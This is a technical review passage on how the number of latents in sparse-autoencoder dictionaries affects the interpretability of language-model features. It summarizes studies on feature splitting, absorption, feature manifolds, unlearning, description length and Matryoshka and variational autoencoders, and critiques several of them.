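According to Chanin and colleagues, as reported by Shi and colleagues, a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its error by mixing correlated features in one latent, which is called **hedging**. Suppose a dictionary has only one latent for the two features above, with the first alone in 30% of inputs and both in 10%. If the latent's direction is $w_1$, the average squared error is 0.10. The best direction, about $0.96w_1+0.29w_2$, reduces the error to 0.07, but the latent then adds a little of "short" to every word starting with S.

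Increasing D reduces hedging but allows more splitting and absorption. If L0 is too low, meaning too few latents are active, latents also mix features. A mixed latent is a mistake only if the model itself represents the features separately, which cannot be determined from the dictionary alone.

On the outputs of attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, He and colleagues found that the dictionary with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than the one with 16,000 at the same L0. They suspect that splitting and absorption are the cause, but did not test this.

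### Why no single size is canonical

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, and atomicity by decomposing latents.

They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, doubling D each time from 768 to 98,304, and also used two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They then inserted a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If the error fell, the latent had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if the error rose, the latent had duplicated information already there.

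They could not test every combination, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. They chose both thresholds after exploring the data.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One fires on "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of about 0.3. When this latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's error rises half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. The other novel latents showed a similar pattern on average, so the smaller dictionary was missing information rather than just describing it coarsely.

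Leask and colleagues call the remaining latents reconstruction latents, because they largely reconstruct what the smaller dictionary already covers. The researchers linked latents from the two dictionaries when the latents' similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. On average, the swaps reduced the error and the number of active latents. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, the researchers moved step by step from 768 to 12,288 latents.

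Some groups showed ordinary splitting. In others, a latent from the larger dictionary resembled several from the smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To investigate this, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the latents' directions instead of on embeddings. This "meta-SAE" described the 49,152 latents of one dictionary with 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each latent.

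The meta-SAE broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, against 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 elements. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the closest ordinary ones made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate.

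Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and that latents in large ones are often not atomic. If so, no single dictionary size D gives a canonical set of latents. They advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, but they give no way to find that size in advance.

The evidence on completeness is stronger than the evidence on atomicity. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Shi and colleagues point out that it also decomposes only the directions, without testing the latents' activations or effects. A model could have a single feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie near those for science and fame.

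Dictionaries of the same size agreed better. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents each from different random starts. According to Shi and colleagues, 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a similarity of at least 0.7. Most latents were therefore reproducible at that size, but this does not show that the size is correct.

### Continuous features

Dates, temperatures and colours vary continuously, and a model may represent them as curves or surfaces in its embedding space. Researchers call these feature manifolds. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask how many latents such features take up. If feature *i* occurs with probability $p_i$ and has $n_i$ latents, the expected loss is

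$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=D$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on that feature. A yes-or-no feature needs only one latent, so the best dictionary contains one latent for each of the D most common features. But for a circle, the loss keeps falling as more latents cover shorter arcs. In an experiment with points on a circle, the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents.

Suppose the features' frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature as $n_i^{-\beta}$. In the best allocation, one more latent reduces the total loss equally wherever it goes, so $p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ must be the same for every feature. This gives

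$$n_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is smaller than α, the sum of these terms stays finite however many features there are, so the most common features take up the same share of the latents at any D. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most common feature would take up about a third of the dictionary. The number of features found grows as $D^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so at these values an autoencoder with ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features.

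Michaud and colleagues also simulated a dictionary in which only the most common feature was continuous. With 100 million latents, it found only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to that one feature.

They leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. The strongest evidence against it comes from autoencoders trained on synthetic manifolds whose points varied in strength as well as position, a setup they consider more realistic. These autoencoders used only about two latents per dimension before the loss levelled off. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, few latents had nearly identical neighbours, although one would expect many if thousands of latents crowded onto one curve.

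Their estimate of α is doubtful. They measured latents' firing frequencies falling with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their own formula is 1 + α, so α would be negative, which is outside the range their theory covers.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested real embeddings from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They say that a dictionary captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it. For example, a circle lies in a plane, so two directions can span it. If no such group exists, separate latents may cover separate stretches of the manifold (which they call shattering), or many overlapping latents may jointly reconstruct it (dilution).

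They trained five types of sparse autoencoder, with D equal to 8 or 16 times the embedding length. For each manifold, they selected latents one at a time by how much of the remaining variance each explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of selected latents passed the number of dimensions of the space containing the manifold, which indicates dilution. For the manifold of years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

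One continuous concept can therefore appear as many latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of latents that tend to fire together or exclude each other. Their method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the groups unreliable because some latents respond to several things, but counting groups might still estimate the number of concepts better than counting latents.

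These results show that manifolds use more latents than necessary, but two dictionary sizes are too few to tell whether the number they use keeps growing with D, which is the question Michaud and colleagues raised.

### A comparison of five sizes

In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) trained dictionaries with about 4,000 to 64,000 latents on every layer of four language models. They first trained the models on facts about invented authors, then tried to make each model "forget" one author by turning down the latents most specific to that author.

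Selectivity is the resulting increase in loss on questions about that author, divided by the increase on questions about the others. The researchers also measured overlap, the number of latents active for both sets of questions divided by the number active for at least one. They interpret high overlap as a sign that latents mix unrelated things.

| Model | Selectivity, 4K | Selectivity, 64K | Overlap, 4K | Overlap, 64K |
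|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 | 0.960 | 0.964 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 | 0.902 | 0.805 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 | 0.902 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 | 0.944 | 0.331 |

Larger dictionaries separated the authors better in the larger models but not in GPT-2 Small. The best dictionary size therefore depends on the model, at least for this task. The result for GPT-2 Medium is uncertain, because selectivity calculated from medians is 2.5 for the smallest dictionary and 2.4 for the largest.

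Hatua and colleagues suggest that better separation explains the gain in selectivity, but the two did not always change together. In Llama, overlap fell from 0.84 to 0.34 between 8,000 and 16,000 latents and then barely changed, while selectivity continued to rise from 4.35 to 6.06. In GPT-2 Large, selectivity rose from 1.10 to 4.32 between 8,000 and 16,000 latents, although overlap fell only from 0.89 to 0.87.

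The sparsity penalty also changed with D. For the GPT-2 models, its weight was inversely proportional to D, so the largest dictionaries had one sixteenth of the smallest ones' weight. For Llama, the weight was constant, but the formula appears to average the activations over all latents, so the penalty on each latent would still shrink as D grew. Some of the effects could therefore come from weaker sparsity rather than from D itself. The measure of interpretability is also limited, because a latent can be specific to one author without having a meaning that a person can recognise.

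### Choosing D by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the embeddings at a given accuracy. They call the result an MDL-SAE, after the principle of minimum description length. Imagine sending embeddings to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the message must identify one of D latents, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and give its activation, which takes B bits. With L0 active latents, the description length satisfies

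$$DL\lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

Their example is a GPT-2 dictionary with D = 25,000, 65 active latents per token and 7 bits per activation. The bound is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the embedding directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. (The dictionary retains 93% of the variance, so the comparison slightly favours it.)

The formula is an upper bound because the order of the active latents does not matter. Leaving out the order of 65 latents saves $\log_2(65!)$, or about 302 bits. Shorter codes for common latents would save more.

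At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so $\log_2 D$ would be about 1,999, and the bound gives 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 because they multiply by the 7 bits instead of adding them. The correct figure still exceeds 1,405, so they are still right that an intermediate dictionary is the most compact.

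Doubling D adds one bit for each active latent. In the GPT-2 example, doubling D shortens the description if the number of active latents falls from 65 to 62 or fewer at the same accuracy. Description length can therefore be lowest at an intermediate D, whereas minimising L0 alone would lead to ever larger dictionaries.

To find the minimum, the user sets an error tolerance, trains several dictionaries that meet it, rounds the activations as far as the tolerance allows, and compares description lengths. Ayonrinde and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits. The dictionary that gave the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Latents in larger dictionaries resembled whole digits, and those in smaller ones resembled small fragments. They also found that the shortest description came at roughly the dictionary size where the number of dead latents began to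 rise, though they did not test this systematically.

The result depends on the tolerance. The table applies the bound, with 7 bits per activation, to the eight GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained:

| D | Active latents per token | Squared error | Bound on bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 695 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 |
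| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

The shortest of these descriptions has 3,072 latents if the error may be at most 2.0, and 12,288 if it may be at most 1.5. A proper search would also vary the sparsity penalty at each size, which might change these choices. But the user would still have to decide how much error to allow, much as when choosing K by fidelity.

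Description length can also indicate when splitting is worthwhile. Suppose two yes-or-no features, A and B, each occur in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The cost of a latent that fires with probability *p* is the entropy

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the features are independent, they occur together in 1% of inputs. Encoding an input then takes 0.94 bits with two latents and 0.95 with three, so splitting does not reduce the number of bits. If the features occur together in 8% of inputs, three latents take only 0.69 bits, so splitting does reduce it. L0 is lower with three latents in both cases, so a criterion based on sparsity would favor splitting in both.

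Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, and a short description may still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the latents for digits by looking at them. They did not test simulatability, which is whether the shortest description helps readers predict a model's output.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder avoids committing to a single size by nesting several dictionaries, like Russian dolls. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that the user chooses increasing sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_L$, the largest of which is D. Training minimises the sum of the errors at all of them:

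$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|x-\hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2$$

The reconstruction $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ uses only the first $m_i$ latents. The first latents have to reconstruct the embedding without the later ones, which encourages them to represent general features. The later latents can add detail.

The example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the latent for "starts with S". If that latent fires with strength 1 − δ on "short", the smallest dictionary's squared error there rises from 1 to 1 + δ², while the full dictionary's sparsity penalty falls by λδ. With both terms in the objective, the best δ is λ/2 instead of 1, so a small penalty causes only a little absorption. But the smallest dictionary can still hedge, because it has too few latents for all the features.

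Martin-Linares and Ling report that, in benchmarks on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka dictionaries showed much less splitting and absorption than other types. Their performance also held steady or improved as D increased, so choosing too large a D may do less harm. The user still has to choose D and the smaller sizes, and training takes more compute because it involves several reconstructions. Bhalla and colleagues still found dilution on continuous features when they averaged over all the dictionary types they tested, including Matryoshka. Shi and colleagues add that the training imposes the nesting, so the nesting is not evidence that the model organises its features this way.

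Martin-Linares and Ling also looked for a small core of useful latents in a dictionary of about 65,000. In each round, they trained a dictionary and scored the latents in its smallest nested part by their effect on the model's next-token predictions. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total score as the core, and used its encoder directions to start the next round. After seven rounds, the last two cores shared 197 latents.

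Dictionaries built around this core of 197 latents did better on several benchmarks. The core can be reused, but its size is not a count of the model's concepts. That size depends on the 90% threshold and on how large the smallest nested part was, since only latents in that part were candidates.

### Variational sparse autoencoders

Baker and Li tested whether random noise could control the level of detail more directly than D does. In a variational sparse autoencoder, the encoder gives each latent a mean μ and a spread σ, then draws the latent's activation at random from the distribution these define. A penalty keeps the distributions close to a standard Gaussian. They hoped the noise would blur the distinctions between nearly identical latents, so that the dictionary would favour general ones.

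When they fixed the spread at 1, the default in existing software, the encoder drew no random values and the penalty became $\tfrac12\|\mu\|^2$. This made the model an ordinary TopK autoencoder with a penalty on squared activations. After matching five implementation details, they found no measurable difference between the two.

The share of variance that the autoencoder explained fell from 90% to 33% when random draws were switched on. Removing the additional penalty raised it only to 35%, so the noise caused most of the drop. The autoencoder kept the 256 largest of 2,048 activations, and the typical gap between the 256th and the 257th was 0.0001. The smallest noise the software allowed was about 0.05, so noise largely determined which latents stayed active. In one trained model, two passes over the same token selected sets of latents with an overlap of 0.11, compared with 0.07 expected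 by chance.

Learned thresholds avoided this problem, but with them strong noise changed how many latents were active. Baker and Li conclude that the variational version does not improve on existing methods. They tested it at one layer of one small model, with a single dictionary size D, so the experiments don't show how the effect of noise changes with D.

The version without noise may even favour redundant latents, because splitting an activation between near-copies lowers the penalty on squared activations. If one latent has an activation of *c*, the penalty is proportional to *c*². If two latents with the same direction each have an activation of *c*/2, the penalty is proportional to 2(*c*/2)², which is half as much.
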